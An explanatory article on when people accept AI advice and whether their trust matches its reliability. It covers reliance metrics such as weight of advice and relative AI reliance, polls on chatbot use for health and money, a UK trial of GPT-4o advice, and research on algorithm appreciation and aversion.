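# Trust in AI advisers: when people accept machine recommendations, and how well their trust matches reliability

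## What trust in a machine adviser means and how it is measured

A machine adviser is a computer system that gives a person a recommendation they can follow or ignore. The term covers both simple statistical formulas, such as a score that predicts whether a borrower will repay, and large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer in ordinary language. Most people use LLMs through chatbots, where they type a question and read a reply. They ask about symptoms, savings, tenancy disputes and washing machines, then decide for themselves what to do. Software that blocks a suspicious card payment without asking anyone is not an adviser, because it leaves no one a decision to make.

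Researchers want to know when people accept machine recommendations, and whether they accept the right ones. Human-factors researchers study autopilots and factory controls, psychologists study how people take advice from one another, and economists and computer scientists run experiments with algorithms and chatbots. These fields use different vocabularies, which causes problems because one study of "trust" may measure how people feel while another measures whether they buy something.

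### Trust, reliance and reliability

Suppose a couple asks a chatbot whether to fix their mortgage rate for two years or five, and it recommends five. Their trust is an attitude, their willingness to depend on the chatbot when a wrong answer could cost them thousands. Their reliance is a behaviour, in this case whether they sign the five-year deal. The chatbot's reliability is how often its answers to such questions are right, or good for the person who asks.

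The couple's opinion of the chatbot, their decision to follow its advice, and its reliability can each change independently. They may think poorly of chatbots but sign anyway because the offer expires on Friday and the broker has no free appointment until after that. They may think highly of this chatbot but reject its advice because they expect to move in three years and forgot to tell it. A software update can also make the chatbot better or worse without changing their opinion of it.

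Much of this vocabulary comes from research on automation. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review published in *Human Factors* in 2004, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review draws on a model by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust, in Lee and See's words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects whether they rely on the machine.

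Lee and See also sort the information that trust can rest on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. The mortgage couple could ask whether the chatbot's earlier answers turned out well, how it arrives at an answer, and whether the company behind it earns anything from five-year deals. They will probably know a little about its earlier answers and almost nothing about the other two.

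People can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its capabilities. The corresponding terms for advice are overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). Underreliance can have many causes, including algorithm aversion, which is a preference for human advice or one's own judgment even when the machine's advice is at least as good.

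This is why high trust is a poor goal. Anything that makes the couple more willing to accept all of the chatbot's answers also makes them accept more of its mistakes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues observe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) that much research nevertheless aimed to maximise acceptance. That makes sense if the advice is always right, or for a financial adviser whose bonus depends on the sale, but the client needs trust that matches the adviser's reliability.

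Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, likewise argues for appropriate rather than maximal trust, and adds that nobody can read it off from how much people use a system. One has to compare the use with evidence of how good the system is. He also warns against treating every refusal as a mistake, since some people turn a machine down on principle, because they want to keep a decision in their own hands. (His survey uses "trust in AI" for the behaviour, which most of the authors above would call reliance. The usage is common in economics, where trust usually has to show itself in a choice before anyone can record it.)

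### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on advice use a design called the judge-advisor system, which psychologists developed to study human advisers. The participant is the judge, and the person or machine giving the advice is the advisor. The participant first answers a question alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Experimenters often pay participants a small amount for correct answers.

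Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a participant whose final answer matches the advice changed their mind or thought so all along.

When the answers are numbers, researchers can express the influence of the advice as the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

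Suppose someone thinks a house will sell for 300,000. An online valuation tool gives 400,000, and the person settles on 350,000. The weight of advice is (350,000 − 300,000) / (400,000 − 300,000), or 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. An average of 0.5 across a group can mean that everyone went halfway, or that half the group adopted the advice and half ignored it.

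The more serious limitation is that the formula leaves out the true price, so the weight of advice is 0.5 whether moving halfway made the estimate better or worse. If the house sells for 400,000, moving halfway cut the person's error from 100,000 to 50,000, and moving all the way would have removed it. If the house sells for 300,000, the person's first estimate was exactly right, and moving halfway introduced an error of 50,000.

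No single weight on advice is correct in every case. If the person's errors and the tool's errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the blend with the smallest expected squared error gives the advice a weight equal to the person's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the person typically misses by 40,000 and the tool by 20,000, the best weight is 40² / (40² + 20²) = 0.8. If the error sizes are swapped, it is 0.2. Someone who uses a weight of 0.5 therefore relies on the tool too little in the first case and too much in the second. The weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced a person, but judging whether that influence was appropriate also requires knowing how accurate the person and the tool are.

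### Switching when wrong, holding firm when right

To judge reliance, a researcher also needs to know the correct answer. For questions with a right and a wrong answer, Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates, using only decisions in which the person and the machine initially disagree. They leave out cases of initial agreement because these cannot show who relied on whom.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, among those where the person was initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was initially right and the advice was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and a person with perfect judgment would score 1 on each.

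In a hypothetical test, a borrower judges which mortgage in each of 100 pairs will cost less over its term. For each pair, a chatbot then recommends one of the two, and the borrower makes a final choice.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | What the borrower does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | keeps the answer | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | switches in 18, stays put in 12 | 18 |
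| Right | Wrong | 10 | holds firm in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 18 / 30 = 0.6, and relative self-reliance is 7 / 10 = 0.7. The 12 cases of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice are underreliance, and the 3 cases of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice are overreliance.

The borrower gets 75 answers right with the chatbot's advice, up from 60 alone, but would have got 80 right by always following it. To beat the chatbot, the borrower had to reject its advice more often when it was wrong than when it was right, and instead rejected wrong advice 7 times and right advice 12 times. The borrower still improved on the unaided score by switching from a wrong answer to a right one more often than the reverse, 18 times against 3. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both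 the person alone and the machine alone, so this borrower doesn't meet their standard.

The two rates always add up to 1 for someone who pays no attention to the quality of the advice. If such a person switches in 40 percent of all disagreements, relative AI reliance is 0.4 and relative self-reliance is 0.6. The borrower's rates add up to 1.3. The extra 0.3 comes from switching more often when the chatbot is right (60 percent of those disagreements) than when it is wrong (30 percent).

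In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 participants each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task that people do only slightly better than chance. They then saw a classifier's prediction and could revise their answer. (The classifier was 86 percent accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right exactly half the time.) Among participants who saw the prediction without an explanation, those whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice 29.6 percent of the time, and those whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9 percent of the time. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1 percent of the time, almost as often as to right advice, which suggests they were reluctant to switch at all. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9 percent figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. The participants'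 accuracy was 55.5 percent before the advice and 53.9 percent after it.

In the experiment, participants who reported more trust in the classifier switched to right advice more often and resisted wrong advice less often, as one would expect if trust raises acceptance of all advice. The associations were small (standardised coefficients of 0.06 and −0.05), and the researchers asked about trust after the task, so some people may have reported trust because they had just taken a lot of advice. Still, a single measure of acceptance would have hidden the lower resistance to wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Participants switched to right advice more often with explanations that included examples than with explanations that listed features, but they resisted wrong advice less often with examples than with no explanation.

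Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the judge-advisor design. People who have already committed to an answer may cling to it, which could partly explain why participants in their study switched so seldom. Few people write down an answer before they consult a chatbot at home, so laboratory figures from this design may understate how readily they accept advice there.

### Calibration and discrimination

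The hotel-review participants lacked discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, case by case. A person can have discrimination without calibration, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse. Calibration is the match between how likely people think the advice is to be right and how often it is right.

Suppose a chatbot is right in 80 of 100 answers about mortgages. A borrower who knows this and gives every answer an 80 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. The average gap between belief and frequency, which researchers call expected calibration error, is zero. But the borrower has no discrimination, which is the ability to tell the right answers from the 20 wrong ones.

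A borrower might give every right answer a 55 percent chance of being right and every wrong answer a 45 percent chance. These estimates are far off, since the true rates are 100 percent and zero. But if the borrower acts on anything rated above 50 percent, they will still accept all the good advice and reject all the bad.

Lee and See make a similar distinction between calibration and resolution. Calibration is how well trust matches a machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds them is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust separates more capable automation from less capable. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only slightly. They add specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Someone may rightly trust a chatbot to explain what an early-repayment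 charge is but doubt what it says about this week's interest rates. Discrimination applies the same idea to individual answers.

Calibration alone is useful because it lets a person decide whether to use an adviser at all. How much discrimination can add depends on the adviser's errors. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Talone, separate random errors from systematic ones. If the errors follow no pattern that a person could notice, the best policy is to always follow an adviser that is better than you on average and never follow one that is worse. Case-by-case judgment can help only when the errors have a pattern. For example, a borrower who learns that the chatbot errs mainly on deals with an unusual fee can look out for unusual fees.

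Some popular measures mix the two abilities together. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the machine when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but notes that the literature has not settled the term's meaning. If this definition is turned into a single score, the share of decisions in which the person relied appropriately, people can score well without telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time scores 80 percent, and anything that makes people more likely to accept advice will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably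 between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against reading the gain as better judgment.

### What studies measure in practice

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that recorded appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance in people's behaviour. They selected these from 729 search results published from 2018 to the end of 2025. They excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so the 22 are probably among the more careful in the field.

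Even among these 22 studies, the measures vary a good deal. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, which shows whether people ended up right but little about how they got there. Thirteen report overreliance and only eight underreliance, an imbalance that Raees and Papangelis criticise. Ten use relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Eight report how often people agreed with the machine and eight how often they switched, but neither measure depends on which answer was correct. Twenty of the 22 studies ask participants for an initial answer before showing them the advice.

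These counts reflect different ideas of what reliance is. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice has over-relied, even if they already held the wrong answer. The view that Schemmer and colleagues introduced counts only people whom the advice led to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Two studies use a third, "dominance" view and judge reliance by whether the machine's influence on the person did good or harm. In the mortgage table, the chatbot is wrong 20 times, and the borrower ends up with its wrong answer in 13 of those cases, 10 by independent error and 3 by switching. The traditional overreliance rate is therefore 13 out of 20, or 65 percent. Schemmer's method excludes the 10 independent errors, which gives 3 out of 10, or 30 percent. The underreliance rate is 12 out of 80 (15 percent) in the traditional view and 12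 out of 30 (40 percent) by Schemmer's method. Two papers could therefore describe identical behaviour, with one reporting mainly overreliance and the other mainly underreliance.

Raees and Papangelis also question the studies' settings. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated system. Most of the studies recorded one-off encounters, although a person who consults the same chatbot every week presumably learns something about it. The measures come mainly from classification tasks, in which the person accepts or rejects a verdict and the researcher knows the correct answer.

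Chatbot advice is hard to score this way. A reply may run to several paragraphs, some sound and some not. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. This is partly true of the choice between a two-year and a five-year mortgage, because the better deal depends on future interest rates and on how much the couple mind uncertainty. A researcher can still ask whether the advice was good given what anyone could have known when they signed, but the rates above would then depend on a judgment that others could dispute.

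Researchers often measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system. Questionnaires are easy to run and have some validity. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The review also says that a high or low score alone cannot establish good judgment. That requires knowing whether the score changes with evidence about the system's performance and whether people's actions suit the stakes.

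Some questionnaires also blur the distinction Lee and See drew between attitude and behaviour. The trust measure in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, combines beliefs about LLMs with intentions to follow their advice and share information with them. Someone who thinks a chatbot is accurate but would never tell it about a medical condition gets a middling score, as does someone who doubts its accuracy but would tell it everything.

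Questionnaire scores only partly predict how often people follow a machine's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and intended reliance tended to follow the system's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means the scores accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people did so.

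## What people say about AI advice and what they do with it

Opinion polls also show that many people use AI for advice but few express much confidence in it. In spring 2026 Gallup asked 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over where they had sought financial guidance in the past year and how confident they were in each source's expertise in managing money. Gallup ran the poll with Edward Jones, a brokerage that sells the services of human advisers. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that three-quarters of the adults had sought guidance. Of these, 73 percent did their own internet research, 32 percent went to a professional adviser and 18 percent used AI tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. Only about 3 in 10 of all adults had at least some confidence in AI, including 3 percent who had a great deal, while 79 percent had at least some confidence in professional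 advisers.

The 18 percent who used AI is a share of the people who sought guidance, while the 3 in 10 who have some confidence in it is a share of all adults. The headline of Fortune's *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (2026) doesn't reflect this difference. Since 75 percent of adults sought guidance, the 18 percent amounts to 13.5 percent of all adults, or about one in seven. So about twice as many adults have some confidence in AI as have used it for financial guidance. Among baby boomers, about 5 percent used it and 15 percent have some confidence in it.

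Given these figures, every user could have had at least some confidence in AI, but most can't have had a great deal. Even if all of the 3 percent with a great deal of confidence were users, they would make up only about a fifth of users.

Relative to their stated confidence in each, people use AI more than they use professional advisers. About 24 percent of all adults used a professional adviser, which is less than a third of the share who have confidence in advisers. The share who used AI is nearly half the share who have confidence in it.

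Gallup found much the same in Canada, where it surveyed 2,117 adults. InvestmentNews' *Advisors, not algorithms, still drive financial fulfillment, says Edward Jones’ David Chubak* (2026) reports AI use of 21 percent, with 4 percent having a great deal of confidence. If the 21 percent is again a share of those who sought guidance, about one in seven Canadian adults used AI.

### What the health polls asked

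More people ask AI about health than about money. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found in February and March that 32 percent of adults had asked an AI tool or chatbot about their physical or mental health in the past year. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34 percent said in June that they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. Two surveys from late 2025 produced lower figures. Gallup and the non-profit West Health found that 25 percent had used AI for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). Pew's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026) reports that 22 percent get health information from chatbots at least sometimes.

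The differences may reflect question wording as much as growth, but use has clearly grown. KFF (2026) found that 29 percent of adults used AI for health at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17 percent in June 2024. In its published wording, KFF asked how often, if at all, people use such tools "to find health information and advice". These figures probably understate how many people read AI-written health advice, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and some people will not count reading one as using AI.

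The polls disagree much more about whether users trust what they read.

| Poll | Who answered | What they rated | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, February–March 2026 | people who had asked AI about physical health in the past year | trust in AI tools to provide reliable health information | 69 percent "a great deal" or "a fair amount" |
| Raynes and Maese, October–December 2025 | people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days | trust or distrust in the information, with a neutral option | 33 percent trust it, 4 percent strongly |
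| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | people who get health information from chatbots | accuracy | 18 percent "extremely" or "very" accurate |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | people who use chatbots for health | helpfulness | 47 percent "extremely" or "very" helpful, 48 percent "somewhat" |

The 18 percent figure for accuracy comes from Healthcare Dive, which also reports that nearly half of users called chatbots very convenient. Someone who thinks a chatbot is usually right but sometimes badly wrong could honestly tell KFF that they trust it a fair amount, Gallup that they neither trust nor distrust it, and Pew that it is somewhat accurate. Only the KFF answer counts as favourable. The drop from 69 to 18 percent could therefore come largely from differences between the questions, and respectable polls can be cited both for and against the claim that users trust chatbots.

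None of these questions is about how often people expect a chatbot to be right, so the answers cannot show whether its users' expectations match its actual accuracy.

### What people did after talking to GPT-4o

Polls about AI use mostly show that people consulted an AI system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a randomised trial to find out whether people follow the advice AI gives them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about their own situation and were then randomly assigned to one of nine groups.

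In eight of the groups, participants discussed their chosen topic with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific and actionable advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, a control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants returned and said whether they had followed the advice.

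In the eight advice groups, 75.6 percent said they had, compared with 59.5 percent in the control group. Giving the model personal details raised the figure slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, with an uncertainty interval from almost zero to 8 percentage points. Neither the safety instructions nor the request for actionable advice made a measurable difference.

Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether people followed only trivial suggestions. They had a language model grade the main advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60 percent of the time, and the rate did not differ reliably between low and high stakes. Among participants with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had followed the advice, the lowest rate for any level of severity.

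The researchers conclude that people did not calibrate their reliance to the stakes, which is different from calibrating it to the advice's reliability. If advice about a serious problem is as sound as advice about a small one, following both equally often need not be a mistake. Higher stakes do call for more checking beforehand, but the rate at which participants followed advice can't show whether they did this. A participant who discussed a job change with their spouse for two weeks before resigning counts the same as one who resigned the next morning.

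#### How much the 75.6 percent can bear

Participants reported whether they had acted on the advice, and nobody observed what they did. They were answering the same researchers who had arranged the conversation and had already asked whether they intended to follow the advice, so some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Others may have misremembered. A 20-minute conversation can also contain a dozen suggestions, so a person who followed one easy suggestion and ignored the rest might well have answered yes.

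Participants in the control group had come to talk about things like gardening or board games, but GPT-4o volunteered advice anyway, about 0.4 pieces per exchange, and nearly 60 percent later said they had followed it. Much of the headline figure therefore reflects how readily people follow, or say they follow, whatever a chatbot suggests.

Comparing the two groups cancels out exaggeration that is equally common in both, which leaves a difference of 16 percentage points. But people may exaggerate more about following health advice, because admitting that they ignored it is probably more awkward than admitting that they never tried a new board game. The advice groups also received more advice, which gave them more chances to follow some of it.

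The trial also did not ask participants for an answer before they saw the advice, so some of those who "followed" it may have been carrying out plans they already had. Participants who found the advice more surprising were more likely to report following it, which suggests that existing plans do not explain every case. But this is only a correlation, as are the findings that younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed advice more often.

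Software screened every reply and replaced those it flagged as potentially harmful. When the researchers reviewed the flagged replies, they judged 0.09 percent of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants. Removing so few can hardly have changed how often people followed advice, but the trial cannot show whether people would have rejected the worst advice, because they never saw it. Participants mostly raised fairly low-stakes problems, and the researchers did not test whether the model's technical advice was accurate.

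GPT-4o was released in May 2024, over a year before the trial began, so the results don't establish how readily people follow newer models. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that personalisation could have a larger effect in products that draw on dozens of earlier conversations. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

#### Following advice without feeling better

The researchers also measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby, but at the follow-up the difference was no longer measurable. Participants who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not. This was just as true in the hobby group, so it may only show that people who are ready to make changes tend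 both to take suggestions and to feel better.

A high following rate is therefore poor evidence that the advice helped people. The well-being result does not show that the advice was bad either, because someone who followed a suggestion to have a mole examined or ask for a pay rise may have been well advised without being any happier three weeks later.

### Why people use advice they say they doubt

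Part of the gap between stated trust and use arises because many of the people who say they distrust AI don't use it. In KFF's March poll, 69 percent of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who had not. Since users made up 29 percent of adults, only about a third of all adults trusted it. Comparing that average with the figures for use could wrongly suggest that people rely on a tool they distrust. Similarly, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60 percent of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, against 21 percent of those who were more concerned. The polls can't show whether trust leads people to use AI or using it leads them to trust it.

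This cannot be the whole explanation, because a third of the recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey said they distrusted the information. The British trial also gave advice to everyone who took part, including people who would never have asked a chatbot for it, and most still said they followed it. (People who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than average, so the trial may understate resistance.)

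Some of the distrust concerns AI companies, or AI's place in society, more than the advice itself. In a CNN poll of June 2026, 69 percent of Americans said they trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). In Lee and See's terms, this is doubt about purpose, and a person can have it while still trusting the AI's performance. Someone may suspect that a company wants to keep them subscribed and still believe its chatbot about whether two common medicines are safe together. This may help explain why use of AI for health kept growing up to mid-2026, even though Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened that year after improving for two years.

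People may also ask AI for advice without intending to act on it alone. Among recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey, 59 percent used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56 percent did so afterwards. KFF found that 58 percent of those who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42 percent of those who asked about their mental health. These people may have treated the chatbot's answer as something to raise at an appointment, which requires little trust.

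In the West Health-Gallup survey, 14 percent of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million US adults, but that doesn't fit their other figures. West Health (2026) estimates that 66 million adults have used AI for health, and 14 percent of 66 million is about 9 million. The percentage is therefore safer to use than the projection. It doesn't show that those people came to harm, since some of the visits may have been unnecessary.

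What people ask about matters too. Gallup asked about expertise in managing money, which suggests handing over decisions about a pension or a portfolio, but many users may have wanted much less. Taha Choukhmane, an economist at MIT, told the Associated Press, in the story Fortune carried, that AI is useful for explaining concepts, such as the difference between a mutual fund and an index fund. A person can reasonably trust a chatbot to explain that difference but not to manage their retirement savings. In health, likewise, 27 percent of adults told KFF they had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about physical conditions, and 16 percent had used it to help decide whether to seek care. The British trial doesn't fit this explanation well, because people reported following consequential advice about as often as minor advice, though those figures rely on self-reports and a machine's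 grading of the stakes.

Cost and access also affect the choice, because some people are choosing between a chatbot and no advice at all. Among people in KFF's survey who used AI for health information, 19 percent said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider, rising to 32 percent of those with household incomes below $40,000. Eighteen percent cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Financially stressed people were also somewhat more likely to use AI for financial guidance. Among Americans who sought such guidance, 21 percent of those Gallup classed as financially stressed used AI, compared with 15 percent of the financially fulfilled. The two groups differed much more in their use of financial advisers, at 14 percent of the stressed and 60 percent of the fulfilled.

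Most users do not say they lack access to professional care. In KFF's poll, the most common major reason, given by 65 percent of users, was wanting quick or immediate information or support. In Pew's June survey, 22 percent of all adults, or about two-thirds of those who use chatbots for health, said they did so because chatbots were cheap or free. Far fewer of KFF's users said they could not afford a provider. Both results can be true, since people may like a free answer even when they could afford an appointment.

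People may feel little need to trust an adviser if they think they can spot its mistakes. In KFF's May poll, 56 percent of all adults, and 69 percent of those who used AI for health at least monthly, were confident that they could tell true from false health information from chatbots. Two years earlier, KFF had found that 56 percent of adults were not confident that they could do so, but that question covered chatbot information in general, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In both polls, people rated their own ability without being shown any chatbot answers to judge.

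## Preferring human or machine advice before seeing how good it is

Someone who consults a chatbot for the first time has not seen how its earlier answers turned out, so they rely on their assumptions about machines, human advisers and the kind of question they are asking. Sometimes they never see a track record. A pension forecast takes decades to prove right or wrong, and a person who turns down a job never finds out how it would have gone.

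Researchers long thought that people preferred human advice before seeing how good it was. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical formulas predicted better than clinical experts, and the experts were sceptical. Decades before anyone tested the idea, anecdotes like this had convinced researchers that people distrust algorithms.

### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people prefer human or machine advice by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then read an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight, attributed to either an algorithm or the average guess of earlier participants, and guessed again. Both labels were true because the algorithm only averaged the earlier guesses.

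The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. The gap was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how attractive, funny and pleasant a stranger would find a possible date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They asked 119 researchers in their field to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to advice labelled as human, but participants gave it about 0.1 less.

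In another experiment, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before anyone had made an estimate. Of those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but participants were more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some of the apparent distrust of machines in earlier studies may therefore have been people's confidence in their own judgment.

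People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. If everyone's errors are independent and about the same size, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5 for the single person and almost 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

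By contrast, 70 experts who worked in US national security relied little on advice when making forecasts and estimating a weight, whether the advice was labeled as human or algorithmic. Among participants given the algorithm's advice, the experts forecast less accurately than members of the public, who had listened to it.

The human advisers in most of these experiments were ordinary participants, and people might reasonably expect an algorithm to beat a stranger at guessing weights. Patients and investors, however, usually compare a machine with a professional. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes two studies from 2021 in which Larkin and colleagues made that comparison. In one, participants imagined having a tumour that might spread or stay harmless, and chose between surgery now and waiting a year. Others imagined owning shares in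 oil and gas companies, and chose between moving the money into renewables now and waiting. Both groups moved further towards advice from a human expert than towards advice from AI.

People moved about as far towards the AI's advice on surgery as on shares, but they moved further towards the human expert's advice on surgery than on shares. They also reported more trust in medical professionals than in financial ones. So the preference for humans was stronger in medicine because of what people thought of doctors, not because they responded differently to the AI.

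The stakes also differed, since Larkin's participants had to imagine their own tumour or savings, while nothing in Logg's experiments affected participants' own lives. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of Logg's paper, suggests that the difference between deciding for oneself and deciding for others could explain why studies disagree.

### Matters of taste and unusual cases

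Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) explain in *Let the Machine Decide* that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks that humans approach with intuition or emotion.

How subjective a task seems depends partly on how someone describes it. Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* covers a study with two Facebook adverts for algorithmic dating advice. One only mentioned the advice. The other added that, according to studies, objective and quantifiable data are the best guide to whom to date, and people were more likely to click on it. The added claim included no information about how good this algorithm was. Clicking also didn't commit anyone to following the advice, so the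 result shows that the wording made people curious, but not whether any of them would have gone on the date.

This can be reconciled with Logg's results, in which participants gave extra weight to algorithms even on pop songs and romance. A song's chart position is a fact that can be checked at the end of the week, even though it depends on subjective tastes. In the romance task, participants were predicting a stranger's taste in dates, whereas the adverts offered people help with their own dating.

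In medicine, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people expect a machine to miss what is particular to them. A patient who once reacted badly to a common drug may accept that a program is more accurate than doctors across thousands of patients but doubt that this holds for her. Such doubt can be reasonable, since a program given only a photograph of a mole can't take into account that the patient's father had melanoma. Patients can tell a chatbot these details, so the belief fits chatbots less well than the systems people had in mind in 2019. Even so, giving GPT-4o personal details in the British trial made people only slightly more likely to say they had followed its advice.

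### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combine these ideas in their Capability-Personalization Framework. They propose that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable at the task and the task needs no personal treatment. Otherwise, people prefer the human. Qin and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis, pooling 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants.

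To compare studies that used different scales, they express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual responses vary). In Logg's weight-guessing experiment, the averages differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.42. Positive values mean people preferred AI, and negative values mean they preferred humans.

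The average d was 0.27 where both conditions held and −0.50 elsewhere. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58 percent of the time in the first case and about 36 percent in the second.

Consider how the account applies to three consumer choices:

- A traveller wonders whether to buy a plane ticket today or wait for the fare to drop. The fare will be the same whoever buys the ticket, and many people would expect software trained on years of prices to beat a travel agent. The traveller should prefer the machine.
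- A man wants to know whether a mole is dangerous. He may believe that AI is better than doctors at recognising skin cancer, but as MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) explains, patients often feel that medical decisions require someone to understand their unique circumstances. He should prefer a doctor.
- A couple finds a damp patch in a house they hope to buy. Damp behaves the same way whoever owns the wall, so they need no personal treatment. If they doubt that software can judge a wall from a photograph, they should still prefer a surveyor.

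The account predicts what these people will prefer, which may not be what serves them best. The traveller could be wrong about the fare software, or the couple about the photograph.

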